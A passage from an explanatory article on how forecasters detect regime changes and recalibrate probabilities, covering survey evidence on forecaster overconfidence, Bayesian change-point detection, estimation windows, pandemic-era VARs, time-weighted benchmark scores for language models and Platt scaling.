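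Widening the range more on the side where the last outcome fell is sensible for someone who cannot tell whether the mean has shifted or volatility has risen, because it allows for similar outcomes without abandoning the old centre. The direction of this asymmetry was consistent across most of the analyses, but its size varied. With controls for volatility, low misses widened the range by 33% overall and high misses by 8%. With controls for everything that affected all executives at a given date, high misses widened it by 23% and low misses had no detectable effect.

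### Why the response faded

Executives who missed on their first response widened their intervals by about 3 points. By the ninth response, the effect had disappeared. Executives who started with the narrowest intervals, under 10 points, widened them by only 0.3 points after a miss, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero, while those who started above 20 points widened theirs by 7.4.

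Boutros and colleagues explain both patterns with a model of someone who uses Bayes' rule to estimate volatility. Suppose a forecaster believes that returns have variance $\sigma^2$, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from $n$ past observations. After a return $r$, when the expected return was $\bar{r}$, the new belief is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{new}} = \frac{n\sigma^2 + (r-\bar{r})^2}{n+1}$$

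Any one surprise matters less as $n$, the number of observations a belief is worth, grows with each new observation. A forecaster who believes the standard deviation is 5.5 points and then sees a return 17 points from the forecast should widen the interval by 33% if the belief is worth 10 observations, 15% if it is worth 25, and 4% if it is worth 100. The average finance chief therefore revised roughly like a Bayesian with 25 years of data.

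It is unclear where such a belief could have come from. In the historical samples that Boutros and colleagues examined, each beginning between 1960 and 2000, the standard deviation was 16 to 17 points. Their model takes the executives' initial overconfidence as given and describes how the executives revised it.

It also explains only part of the fading. Going from 25 observations to 34 would reduce the widening from 15% to 12%, not to zero. One reason for the rest may be that annual returns measured a quarter apart share nine months, so a single fall in the market can make an executive who answers every quarter miss several times. The later misses warrant a weaker response. Boutros and colleagues also suggest anchoring, in which people start from their existing belief and stop adjusting too soon.

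The model fits the order of hits and misses less well. Executives who hit and then missed ended with intervals 2.8 points narrower than at the start, while those who missed and then hit ended 2.4 points wider. Boutros and colleagues attribute this to beliefs growing firmer after the first outcome. But the formula adds up the squared surprises, so the same two returns lead to the same final belief in either order. Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation, since executives who hit first had probably started with unusually wide intervals.

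The main weakness of this kind of learning in a regime-change year is that it treats volatility as constant. If volatility were constant, forecasters would be right to respond less with each year of experience. But after a lasting rise in volatility, the most experienced forecaster would be the slowest to adapt.

### How well economists know their own uncertainty

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists each quarter to forecast growth, inflation and other quantities. In *Surveys of Professionals*, Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) report that the panel averages about 40 people. Most of those who answered a question about their methods said they adjusted a model's results using their own judgement. For some quantities, forecasters also assign probabilities totalling 100% to a set of ranges, such as growth of 1% to 2% or 2% to 3%, and researchers calculate a standard deviation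 from these probabilities.

In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), New York Fed economist Marco Del Negro compared these stated uncertainties with actual errors from 1982 to 2022. He divided the squared forecast error by the variance the forecaster stated. The ratio should average one. For forecasts one to two years ahead, it was between two and four for both growth and inflation, so forecasters were overconfident. For forecasts less than a year ahead, it was below one, so they were slightly underconfident.

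Forecasters who understate the variance by a factor of two to four understate the standard deviation by a factor of 1.4 to 2. If the errors were normally distributed, their 80% intervals would cover between 48% and 63% of outcomes. The finance chiefs understated the variance by a factor of almost ten. Del Negro's estimates are imprecise, and for inflation the margin of error at every horizon includes a factor of one, which would mean the variance was not understated.

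In a companion article, *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Del Negro asks whether forecasters make larger errors when they say they are less certain. He estimates the percentage change in the typical error when stated uncertainty changes by 1%. An estimate of one means the two change in proportion, and zero means stated uncertainty does not predict the size of the error. The estimates were indistinguishable from one for forecasts of growth and inflation up to three quarters ahead. They were between 0.2 and 0.5 for inflation at long horizons, and small and indistinguishable from zero for growth more than five quarters ahead.

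Del Negro concludes that forecasters have a good grasp of how uncertain the present is but can't predict how uncertain the future will be. So when professionals widen their ranges after a shock, the extra width helps predict how large the error will be for the current year but is little help for the year after next.

People who use these ranges to track changes in uncertainty should compare surveys taken at the same time of year. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2025), in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, show that stated variance falls as the target date approaches, as expected when forecasters are learning. A range that narrows between spring and autumn therefore doesn't show that a forecaster thinks the shock has passed.

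### The questionnaire changed in the same quarter

In 2020, when the pandemic struck, average stated uncertainty about the next year's growth doubled in Del Negro's data. The increase may partly reflect a change in the survey rather than a response to the shock. Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters*, point out that the survey widened its answer ranges for growth in the second quarter of that year. Until then, every closed range had been 1 point wide. The organisers kept the same number of ranges and left the middle one at 1 point, but widened its neighbours to 1.5 points and made the widest 6. A forecaster who spread probability over the same number of ranges as before would appear more uncertain without having changed their mind.

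Knüppel and Pavlova measured this effect using an earlier change to the survey. In 2014, the survey narrowed its ranges for inflation in the GDP deflator from 1 percentage point to 0.5 but kept the same ranges for two other inflation measures. Stated uncertainty fell sharply for the first measure and stayed roughly level for the other two, although inflation itself had not become noticeably steadier. A forecaster with a fixed distribution in mind would have needed about twice as many ranges to express it, but the average number used rose only from four to five.

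Knüppel and Pavlova assume that the stated standard deviation $\sigma$ depends on the width of the ranges $x$ as

$$\sigma = c\,x^{\gamma}$$

where $c$ is the level of uncertainty that forecasters would state with 1-point ranges. If γ is 0, the width makes no difference, which is what most earlier research took for granted. If γ is 1, forecasters fill the same number of ranges however wide they are. Using data from 2010 to 2019, when the other two measures showed least sign of any real change, they estimate γ at 0.56. Halving the ranges therefore lowers the stated standard deviation by about a third.

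The new growth ranges had different widths, so Knüppel and Pavlova calculated a single equivalent width, $x$. They recalculated the standard deviation of the probabilities forecasters gave after the change as if every range were still 1 point wide, then divided the actual standard deviation by the result to get $x$. Dividing the stated standard deviation by $x^{0.56}$ removes the estimated effect of the questionnaire.

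After this adjustment, stated uncertainty about growth still rose in 2020 to its highest level since the data begin in 1981, but by much less than the raw figures suggest. By early 2025 it had returned to about its pre-pandemic level. Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of the adjusted rise. For forecasts of the next year's growth, the equivalent width stayed below 2 points, so the new ranges can have raised stated uncertainty by at most 47%. If the raw figure doubled, stated uncertainty rose by at least 36% after removing the effect of the new ranges.

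Knüppel and Pavlova base the adjustment on a single halving of the inflation ranges in a calm period, but apply it to a much larger and uneven change in the growth ranges during a pandemic, so the true effect could well have been different. Some of the 2020 increase was almost certainly real, but nobody can say precisely how much.

The same problem affects the evidence on overconfidence. Knüppel and Pavlova's figures imply that with 1-point ranges, the variance forecasters state in the first quarter for the next year's growth is about a third of the average squared error, even excluding the extreme year 2020. That agrees with Del Negro's estimate. But Knüppel and Pavlova also calculate that 2.5-point ranges would make the two roughly equal. Changing the form could therefore remove most of the measured overconfidence on average, without forecasters learning anything. Forecasters seem to have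 only a loose idea of their own uncertainty, so the ranges on the form partly shape their answers.

### Inflation, where the ranges stayed the same

The ranges for inflation did not change in 2020, so inflation is a useful comparison. Del Negro found that average stated uncertainty about next year's inflation rose somewhat, but not dramatically, between 2020 and 2022, although most forecasters raised their central forecasts sharply. In Knüppel and Pavlova's adjusted data, uncertainty about the GDP deflator has been above its long-run average since 2020.

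The data are harder to interpret for 2022, when inflation peaked, than for 2020, because forecasters in 2022 put much of their probability in the highest range, which had no upper limit. Knüppel and Pavlova treat such a range as twice as wide as the one next to it, but forecasters may have had much higher inflation in mind than this implies. The assumption partly explains the relatively low uncertainty measured that year.

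Forecast errors grew far more than stated uncertainty did. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) compares several groups' average absolute errors before and after the pandemic began. The figures are in percentage points, and core inflation excludes food and energy.

| Forecasts for one year ahead | Before the pandemic | From spring 2020 to the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
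| Federal Reserve policymakers, core inflation | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters, core inflation | 0.34 | 1.54 |
| Blue Chip panel of economists, consumer prices | 0.70 | 2.57 |
| Households, University of Michigan survey, consumer prices | 1.22 | 2.18 |
| Households, New York Fed survey, consumer prices | 1.83 | 2.55 |

Professional forecasters' errors for core inflation were four and a half times as large as before. Hindsight makes this look worse than it was, since nobody could have been expected to foresee the invasion of Ukraine. Still, the surveys show no sign that forecasters widened their inflation ranges too much after the surprise.

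### Central forecasts of inflation moved too slowly

When forecasters raise a central forecast, they have overcorrected if outcomes tend to fall short of the new figure, and undercorrected if outcomes tend to exceed it.

Forecasters mostly did not recalibrate during the inflation surge. In December 2020, Federal Reserve policymakers' median projection for core inflation in 2022 was 1.9%. A year later, with inflation already high, they raised it to 2.7%, but the outcome was 4.7%. Professional forecasters made almost the same mistake. According to a Chicago Fed article, both groups expected inflation to come down faster than it did.

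The San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024) follows policymakers' projections for each calendar year from about three years ahead. These projections always started near 2%. Policymakers then lowered them by an average of 0.54 percentage points for 2012 to 2020 and raised them by 2.57 points for 2021 to 2023. The article concludes that policymakers adjusted too slowly in both periods, based partly on the finding that larger cumulative revisions went with smaller remaining errors.

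That correlation is weak evidence, because for any given year the first projection, the revisions so far and the remaining error must add up to the outcome, so a larger revision towards the outcome leaves a smaller error. The long run of revisions in the same direction is stronger evidence, because policymakers who had absorbed all the news at once would have been as likely to lower the next projection as to raise it. However, the second period covers only three years, all affected by the same surge.

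Clements (2024), in *Survey respondents' inflation forecasts and the COVID period*, looked at whether economists abandoned their usual methods. For each member of the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a long enough record, he used their pre-2020 forecasts to estimate a Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment, then checked how well it accounted for their forecasts from 2020 to 2022. Forecasts for the current quarter departed from the old relation more than usual, so economists did take account of news about the pandemic. The median forecast for three quarters ahead stayed near 2% throughout, consistent with the old relation.

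A very simple rule, which used the average inflation rate of the previous four quarters as the forecast, was about 10% more accurate than the typical economist one and two quarters ahead, and about equally accurate three quarters ahead. The economists were clearly better for the current quarter. Clements warns against generalising from such a short and unusual period.

Households' forecasts resemble this rule's because, according to the Chicago Fed article, households tend to expect current inflation to continue, which served them well in 2021 and 2022. They had also expected higher inflation than professionals did before the pandemic, so their success might have come from a standing upward bias. But households still did better after each group's earlier average error was subtracted, with an average error of about 2.5 points compared with 3.0 for the Blue Chip economists.

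Goodspeed (2022) compared consumers' inflation forecasts with those of professional economists in US surveys from 1946 to 2022. Professionals were more accurate overall, but only because of periods when inflation was low and stable. Consumers did better when inflation was high and when it moved from one regime to another, in either direction. Professionals' methods may suit a stable regime so closely that they make forecasts less accurate when it ends.

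The slow revisions match the laboratory finding, part of system neglect, that people underreact to clear signals of change, but they don't prove that the cause was the same. Policymakers based their projections on interest rates that they thought would bring inflation back to their 2% target, so a projection near 2% was partly a statement of policy.

### Where forecasters did overcorrect

The most direct evidence of overcorrection comes from forecasts of government budgets. Chocobar, Claeys and Poplawski-Ribeiro, in the *Journal of Forecasting*, studied individual experts' forecasts of the budget balance in four large economies from 1993 to 2023. Over the whole period, the experts failed the standard tests of rationality, which Chocobar and colleagues attribute to overly pessimistic reactions to sudden large shifts, such as the global financial crisis and the pandemic.

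Federal Reserve policymakers may also have overcorrected late in the inflation surge, after two years of forecasting inflation too low. Buiter and Rahbari (2024) note that in June 2023, the median Federal Reserve projection for core inflation at the end of that year was 3.9%. Individual projections ranged from 3.6% to 4.5%, and the outcome was 3.2%, below all of them. But this is one forecast of one quantity, and inflation may simply have fallen unexpectedly fast.

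Other researchers do report widespread overreaction to inflation news. In *Behavioral Underpinnings of Overreaction in Inflation Expectations Across Economic Agents*, Cornand, Hubert and Portier find it among individual households, firms, professional forecasters and policymakers. *Long-Run Inflation Expectations* (2025), a Chicago Fed working paper, finds that professionals' long-run expectations overreact to news and attributes this partly to overconfidence in their private information.

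These findings are consistent with the slow response of the median forecast. Suppose inflation will rise by 2 points, and each forecaster has a different noisy signal of the rise. Given the noise, each should raise their forecast by 40% of what their signal suggests, but they are overconfident and raise it by 60%. Each forecaster has overreacted to their own evidence, but the errors in the signals cancel out across the group, so the average forecast rises by only 1.2 points. Telling each forecaster to revise less would improve the individual forecasts but make the average worse.

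The direction of the error can also change over time. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* finds that they do not, and links the changes to unforeseeable shifts in the economy. The newsletter *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026) describes a study by Stillwagon (2026) that applied the usual test, a regression of errors on revisions, to the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The conclusions reversed once the analysis allowed for breaks in the relation between errors and revisions.

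The same newsletter cites research finding that the European Central Bank's inflation forecasts were biased mainly when inflation was above 1.8%. A single correction estimated from the whole record would therefore be too large when inflation was low and too small when it was high.

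## Deciding whether the regime has changed and which past outcomes still count

Before recalibrating, a forecaster has to judge whether the process has changed and, if so, which past outcomes still help predict the next one. The simplest evidence of a change is the number of missed forecasts.

### Counting misses

Suppose a forecaster gave ten 80% intervals for the past year, and six missed. If the intervals were calibrated and the outcomes independent, the probability of exactly $k$ misses would be

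$$\binom{10}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{10-k}$$

Adding this up from six misses to ten gives 0.6%.

To get from that figure to the probability that the intervals are still sound, the forecaster also needs to know how likely six misses would be after a regime change and how common regime changes are. Suppose a change gives each interval a 50% chance of missing, which is roughly what a doubling of volatility does. The probability of exactly six misses is then 20.5%, compared with 0.55% if nothing has changed, which makes six misses 37 times as likely after a change. A forecaster who started with a 10% probability of a change should now put it at 81%.

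The shared causes described earlier make this evidence much weaker. Suppose one year in ten brings a shock that gives each interval a 60% chance of missing. In other years the chance is 15.6%, so the intervals still cover 80% of outcomes in the long run. The correlation between any two misses is only 0.11. Even so, the probability of six or more misses without a regime change rises to 6.5%, ten times the earlier figure. After six misses, the probability that the regime has changed is 46% rather than 81%. A second year with six misses would raise it to 87% if shocks are independent from year to year.

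A forecaster who waits for stronger evidence will raise fewer false alarms but take longer to notice a real change. Under the same assumptions as above, the table shows the average waiting times for a forecaster who publishes ten intervals a year and judges each year separately.

| Misses that trigger an alarm | Years between false alarms, independent misses | Years between false alarms, shared shocks | Years to detect a real change |
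|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 8 | 7 | 1.2 |
| 5 or more | 30 | 11 | 1.6 |
| 6 or more | 157 | 15 | 2.7 |

Raising the threshold from four misses to six makes false alarms about nineteen times rarer if misses are independent, but only about twice as rare if they come from shared shocks, because a single bad year easily produces six misses. Waiting for a second bad year works better. A forecaster who acts only after five or more misses two years running will raise a false alarm about once in 124 years, but will need about four years to detect a real change.

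### Change-point detection

A count of misses ignores their order and how far each fell outside its interval. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that uses both. It updates after every outcome and forecasts the next one, whereas most earlier Bayesian methods divided a record into regimes only once it was complete.

The method estimates the run length, the number of outcomes since the last change, by assigning a probability to every possible value. It also needs a hazard rate $H$, the probability that the regime changes before the next outcome. If changes come once every 20 years on average, and are equally likely however long the regime has lasted, $H$ is 5% a year.

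When a new outcome arrives, the calculation has four steps:

1. For each possible run length $r$, predict the new outcome from the latest $r$ outcomes alone. Let $\pi_r$ be the probability density that this prediction gave to what actually happened.
2. Multiply the probability of each run length by its $\pi_r$, so that run lengths that predicted well gain weight.
3. Move a share $1-H$ of each result to run length $r+1$, since the regime may continue, and a share $H$ to run length 0, since the next outcome may start a new regime.
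4. Divide everything by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

In symbols, with $x_{1:t}$ for all outcomes up to time $t$, steps 1 to 3 are

$$P(r_t = r+1,\, x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_r\,(1-H)$$

$$P(r_t = 0,\, x_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_r\,H$$

With a constant hazard, run length 0 always has probability exactly $H$, because a change that comes after the latest outcome hasn't affected any data. Evidence of a change appears in the probabilities of run lengths 1, 2 and so on.

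### A short numerical run

Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for ten years in a single regime, varying around the regime's mean with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The hazard rate is 5% a year. The forecaster describes a new regime's unknown mean with a normal distribution centred on 2% with a standard deviation of 3 points. In year 11, inflation is 5%.

If the old regime continues, the prediction for year 11 has a standard deviation of 1.05 points and gives an outcome of 5% a density of 0.0063. If a new regime has begun, the standard deviation is 3.16 points and the density is 0.0804. Multiplying these densities by the prior probabilities of the old and new regimes, 95% and 5%, gives 0.0060 and 0.0040. The probability that a new regime began in year 11 is therefore 40%, so the old regime is still the more likely explanation, even though the outcome is three standard deviations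 from the mean it predicts.

What happens in year 12 settles most of the doubt. The table compares another 5% with a return to 2%.

| Outcomes after the first ten years | Old regime continues | New regime began in year 11 | New regime began in year 12 | Forecast for the next year | Standard deviation of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100% | – | – | 2.0% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 60% | 40% | – | 3.2% | 1.8 |
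| 5%, then 5% | 6% | 91% | 3% | 4.6% | 1.6 |
| 5%, then 2% | 90% | 7% | 3% | 2.3% | 1.3 |

Each forecast in the table is an average over the possible run lengths, weighted by their probabilities, so the forecaster never has to declare that the regime has changed. The same probabilities determine how much of the old record to keep. After the first 5%, a forecast based on all eleven years gets a weight of 57%, one based on year 11 alone gets 38%, and the initial assumption about new regimes gets 5%. After the second 5%, the weight on the full record drops to 6%.

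The forecast is also most uncertain just after the first surprise, when the forecaster doesn't know whether one year of data counts or eleven. Adams and MacKay found a similar pattern in 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, where the predictive variance rose immediately after each change. They also applied the method to daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975 and to a century of coal-mining disasters. These were demonstrations in which they chose the hazard rate themselves each time and didn't count false alarms.

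That choice matters a lot when data are scarce. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) explains that a higher hazard rate makes the method more sensitive. In the inflation example, a hazard of 2% a year gives a 21% probability of a new regime after the first 5% reading, while a hazard of 10% gives 59%. A record of one change in twenty years fits both rates equally well.

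The result also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A normal distribution makes extreme years within a regime very rare, so the method can easily classify an outlier as a regime change. If one year in twenty is three times as volatile as the rest, the 40% in the example drops to about 30%.

### Fixed windows and exponential discounting

Simpler methods give recent outcomes more weight without estimating the probability of a change. A fixed window weights the latest outcomes equally and ignores the rest. Exponential discounting multiplies each outcome's weight by a factor $\delta$ for every period that passes, so the weight of old outcomes shrinks but never reaches zero.

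To compare the two, it helps to calculate an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted outcomes that would give an equally precise average. For weights $w$ on independent outcomes from a long record, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta}$$

With a yearly discount factor of $\delta = 0.8$, an exponentially discounted average has the same effective sample size as a fixed nine-year window. Three years after a regime change, the discounted average still gives the old regime 51% of the weight, while the fixed window gives it 67%. After nine years, the window contains nothing from the old regime, but the discounted average gives it 13%. Discounting therefore adapts faster at first but takes longer to finish. Both methods throw away useful information when the regime hasn't changed.

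### Why some older outcomes still help

Adams and MacKay assume that the parameters before and after a change are unrelated, so once a change is certain, their method gives earlier outcomes no weight. But real changes are often partial. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that a forecaster who knows exactly when a change happened can still forecast more accurately by including some earlier data.

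The simplest case is estimating a mean that has shifted by $d$ standard deviations, when volatility is unchanged. The forecaster has $n$ outcomes from after the change and adds $m$ from before it, so that old outcomes make up a share $a = m/(m+n)$ of the total. The average is then off by $a \times d$, but random noise affects it less because it includes more outcomes. Its expected squared error, in units of the variance, is

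$$a^2 d^2 + \frac{1}{m+n} = a^2 d^2 + \frac{1-a}{n}$$

This is lowest when $a = 1/(2nd^2)$. If that formula gives 1 or more, it is lowest when the forecaster uses the whole record. The table applies this rule to a forecaster with four outcomes from after the change and forty from before.

| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Error using new outcomes only | Best number of old outcomes to add | Error with the best mix | Error using everything |
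|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 3.33 |

After a small shift, even using all forty old outcomes is slightly better than relying on four new ones. After a large one, it is disastrous. (The errors in the table come on top of the unavoidable variation in the next outcome, which is 1 in these units.)

Pesaran and Timmermann prove a similar result for regressions. The forecaster should give old data more weight when the shift is small, when few new outcomes are available, and when volatility rose at the change, since the old outcomes are then less noisy than the new ones. If only volatility rose, the forecaster should estimate the mean from the whole record but the width of the forecast interval from the new outcomes alone.

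Forecasters rarely know when a regime changed or by how much. Pesaran and Timmermann tested several methods on simulated series, running each design 5,000 times. The table covers series of 100 observations, with any change coming after the 75th. It compares each method's mean squared forecast error with the error from using all the data, so negative figures are improvements.

| What changed | Estimate the date, then use only later data | Average the forecasts from windows of many lengths |
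|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +2% | +3% |
| The series became less persistent | −35% | −27% |
| Another variable's effect grew by half | −14% | −21% |
| The standard deviation of shocks quadrupled | +21% | +4% |

Allowing for a change that never came made forecasts 2% or 3% worse, which was far smaller than the improvement when a change affected the relationships in the model. Averaging across windows doesn't require a date for the change, and it did better when the change was harder to detect. It was also much safer when only volatility had changed.

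Pesaran and Timmermann also tried estimating the best share of old data directly, but this usually did slightly worse than using only data from after the estimated change. It requires estimates of both the date and the size of the change, and errors in either can cancel out the benefit. The simpler method also included some old data. In the simulations with the largest changes, it placed the change at observation 62 on average rather than 75, so about 13 of the observations it treated as new were old.

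### What economists did with the data from 2020

Forecasters have reason to doubt the old outcomes after a regime change and the new ones after an outlier. In 2020, economists had to decide whether they were seeing a regime change or an outlier before they could know. US unemployment rose by about 10 percentage points in April, roughly a hundred times its typical monthly change.

The standard forecasting tool in macroeconomics is the vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts several series from their own and each other's past values. *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2020) found that treating a few months of pandemic data as ordinary observations made a VAR's estimated responses to a rise in unemployment explosive.

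They kept the data but allowed for larger shocks. They multiplied the normal size of shocks by a separate factor for each month from March to May 2020, and estimated the factors at about 17, 70 and 20. An observation's weight falls with the square of its factor, so April counted for about 1/4,900 as much as a normal month. The estimated relations between the variables were much the same as if they had dropped the three months.

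The forecast ranges differed. A model that leaves out the pandemic months keeps its old estimate of volatility, and Lenza and Primiceri warned that this "vastly underestimates uncertainty". They assumed instead that the excess volatility would fade by 20% a month. Volatility that was 20 times its old level in May 2020 would then be 16 times that level in June and 2.3 times in May 2021. But their data ended in May 2020, so the rate of fading was purely an assumption. In the journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that dropping the data "may underestimate uncertainty".

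Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, tested the simpler approach by publishing forecasts of eleven US series each month from April 2020 to August 2021, using a model estimated on data up to January 2020. The early forecasts were poor. In May 2020 the model predicted that GDP would remain 15% to 20% below its pre-pandemic level until the end of 2021 and that unemployment would stay above 13%, but GDP recovered to its old level and unemployment fell below 6%. From July 2020 onwards, the forecasts were about as accurate as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

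The May forecast failed even though the estimation excluded pandemic data. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can happen. If a model expects a series to keep a fixed share of its latest value, an extreme latest value distorts the forecast, even if economists estimated that share carefully. Forecasters therefore have to decide separately whether to use an observation to estimate the model and whether to start the forecast from it.

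Schorfheide and Song compared four treatments of the 2020 data for forecasts made in January and July 2021. The central forecasts were mostly similar, but the forecast intervals differed in width. Ending the estimation sample in January 2020 gave the narrowest intervals. Dropping only March to June 2020 gave slightly wider ones, and keeping every month as ordinary data widened them further. Lenza and Primiceri's method gave the widest by a clear margin, because its volatility estimate declined slowly. Schorfheide and Song judged that method's GDP intervals unreasonably wide in hindsight and recommended dropping the four months.

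Their judgement is weaker evidence than a test of coverage because it comes from inspecting charts of a single recovery. The disagreement is also partly about timing. In mid-2020 nobody knew how long the turbulence would last, so a wide range was sensible. By 2021 there was evidence that the turbulence had eased. But unemployment fell faster than the narrow 90% range from July 2020 allowed, and the forecasts from late 2020 had inflation staying around 2% throughout 2021, as did the professional forecasters'. Treating 2020 as an outlier worked well for forecasting GDP, which returned to its earlier level, but it did not help forecasters anticipate the rise in inflation.

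Carriero and colleagues use the data to estimate how persistent each rise in volatility is, whereas conventional models with changing volatility treat every rise as persistent. They added a factor that normally equals 1 but occasionally jumps to between 2 and 20 for a single month, and they also allowed for smaller, more frequent spikes. With this addition, forecast uncertainty still increased in 2020, but less than in conventional models. Treating the outliers as missing data produced considerably narrower forecast ranges.

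Allowing for one-off spikes improved the model's fit in turbulent periods, including some before the pandemic, while the conventional model fitted best in the calm years from 1985 to 2007. In forecasts for 1975 to 2017, the version with both kinds of spike was modestly more accurate than the conventional one. Cascaldi-Garcia's *Pandemic Priors* also supports a middle course, since the setting that worked best there discounted most, but not all, of the information from the pandemic months.

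### Weighting evaluations of language models by date

People choosing between language models also have to decide which past results still count. A benchmark score usually averages over all the test questions, whatever their date. Thomas and colleagues tested whether forecasting methods could use a model's earlier scores to predict its score in the next period more accurately than this average. They used the 19 models and 12 sets of tasks mentioned earlier. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points.

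| Method | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier periods | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Linear trend | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Latest period only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Exponential smoothing, a form of exponential discounting, clearly beat using the latest period alone for monthly scores but not for yearly ones, probably because a month has fewer questions and so a noisier score. Pesaran and Timmermann's formula involves the same tradeoff between noise and outdated evidence. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, using only the latest month cut the error by 45% compared with averaging all earlier months, and none of the more elaborate methods did better.

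Better forecasts also led to better choices between models. Thomas and colleagues counted how often each method picked a model that scored more than two points below the best available one. With yearly data, the time-aware methods roughly halved these mistakes. In the most striking case, sorting research papers by subject from their titles, choosing by the overall average meant picking Llama-3.1-70B in all eleven years tested, although the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B was best in ten of them.

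A lower forecast error does not guarantee a better choice of model. With monthly data, relying on the latest month reduced the error by 20% compared with using the overall average, but led to worse model choices. Most of the improvement came from errors common to all 19 models, such as those in a month of unusually hard questions, which don't affect the ranking. After Thomas and colleagues removed this shared part, the reduction was only 3%. With Chronos-2, the reduction was still 23%, and the model choices did improve.

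These results concern gradual drift, so they do not show how well the same methods would cope with a regime change.

The best window also depended on the subject. Thomas and colleagues trained small models on either all the web text available up to a given year or only the latest five years of it. The models trained on recent text usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical papers better, but had no clear advantage on scientific preprints. Testing both versions on the latest year's data identified the better one for the following year in 97% of cases. For web pages, testing on five-year-old data identified the better one only 51% of the time, which is about chance.

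## Correcting probabilities when few new outcomes are known

Once a forecaster has decided which past outcomes are still relevant, only ten or twenty may be left. That may be enough to show that the stated probabilities are wrong, but not to estimate the right ones precisely. Forecasters therefore usually choose a correction with only one or two parameters.

### Platt scaling

The log-odds, or logit, of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It is 0 for 50%, 1.39 for 80% and −1.39 for 20%. Platt scaling puts the log-odds through a straight line and converts the result back into a probability:

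$$p' = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Platt developed the method in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw scores are not probabilities. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives his original formula, which uses those scores directly. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses the version above, which suits forecasts that are already probabilities.

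| Stated probability | $a$ = 0.5, $b$ = 0 | $a$ = 1.5, $b$ = 0 | $a$ = 1, $b$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 1% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 80% | 67% | 89% | 92% |
| 95% | 81% | 99% | 98% |

The slope $a$ corrects overconfidence when it is below 1, by moving forecasts towards 50%, and underconfidence when it is above 1, by moving them away from 50%. The offset $b$ corrects forecasts that are consistently too low or too high. Forecasters usually choose the values of $a$ and $b$ that minimise log loss, the average of $-\ln$ of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, on resolved questions.

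*CaliPPer* (2026), a paper on predicting which molecules bind to each other, points out that the correction never changes the order of the forecasts as long as $a$ is positive.

### When only the base rate has changed

If a regime change alters only the base rate, a forecaster can calculate $b$ without fitting anything. Let $\pi$ be the old base rate and $x$ the information about a case. In odds form, Bayes' theorem is

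$$\frac{P(\text{event}\mid x)}{P(\text{no event}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{event})}{P(x\mid \text{no event})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If events and non-events each look the same as before, the first factor on the right stays the same. The new odds are then the old odds times

$$\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi'$ is the new base rate. If the base rate rises from 10% to 35%, this factor is 0.538 / 0.111, or 4.85. A forecast of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 1.21, or a probability of 55%. This is Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = \ln 4.85 = 1.58$.

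Counting loans gives the same answer. Suppose a lender forecasts a 5% chance of default for 600 borrowers and a 20% chance for another 300. Both forecasts are right, so 30 of the first group and 60 of the second default. The second group contains two thirds of the 90 defaulters and about 30% of the 810 who repay. If 315 of the next 900 borrowers default and those shares hold, the lender will give a 20% forecast to 210 borrowers who default and 173 who repay. Of those 383 borrowers, 55% will default.

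The new base rate is uncertain when few outcomes are known. If seven of the first twenty new loans default, the observed rate is 35%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 57%. The corrected forecast could then range from 33% to 75%. An outside figure, such as a national default rate, may be a better guide than the lender's twenty loans.

A forecaster can also estimate the new base rate before any outcomes arrive. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) cites a method for this, Black Box Shift Estimation by Lipton and colleagues, which relies on the same assumption. In the example, the share of borrowers with a 20% forecast rises from 33% to 43%. Defaulters get that forecast 67% of the time and other borrowers get it 30% of the time, so a 43% share implies a default rate of 35%.

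### When the relation has changed too

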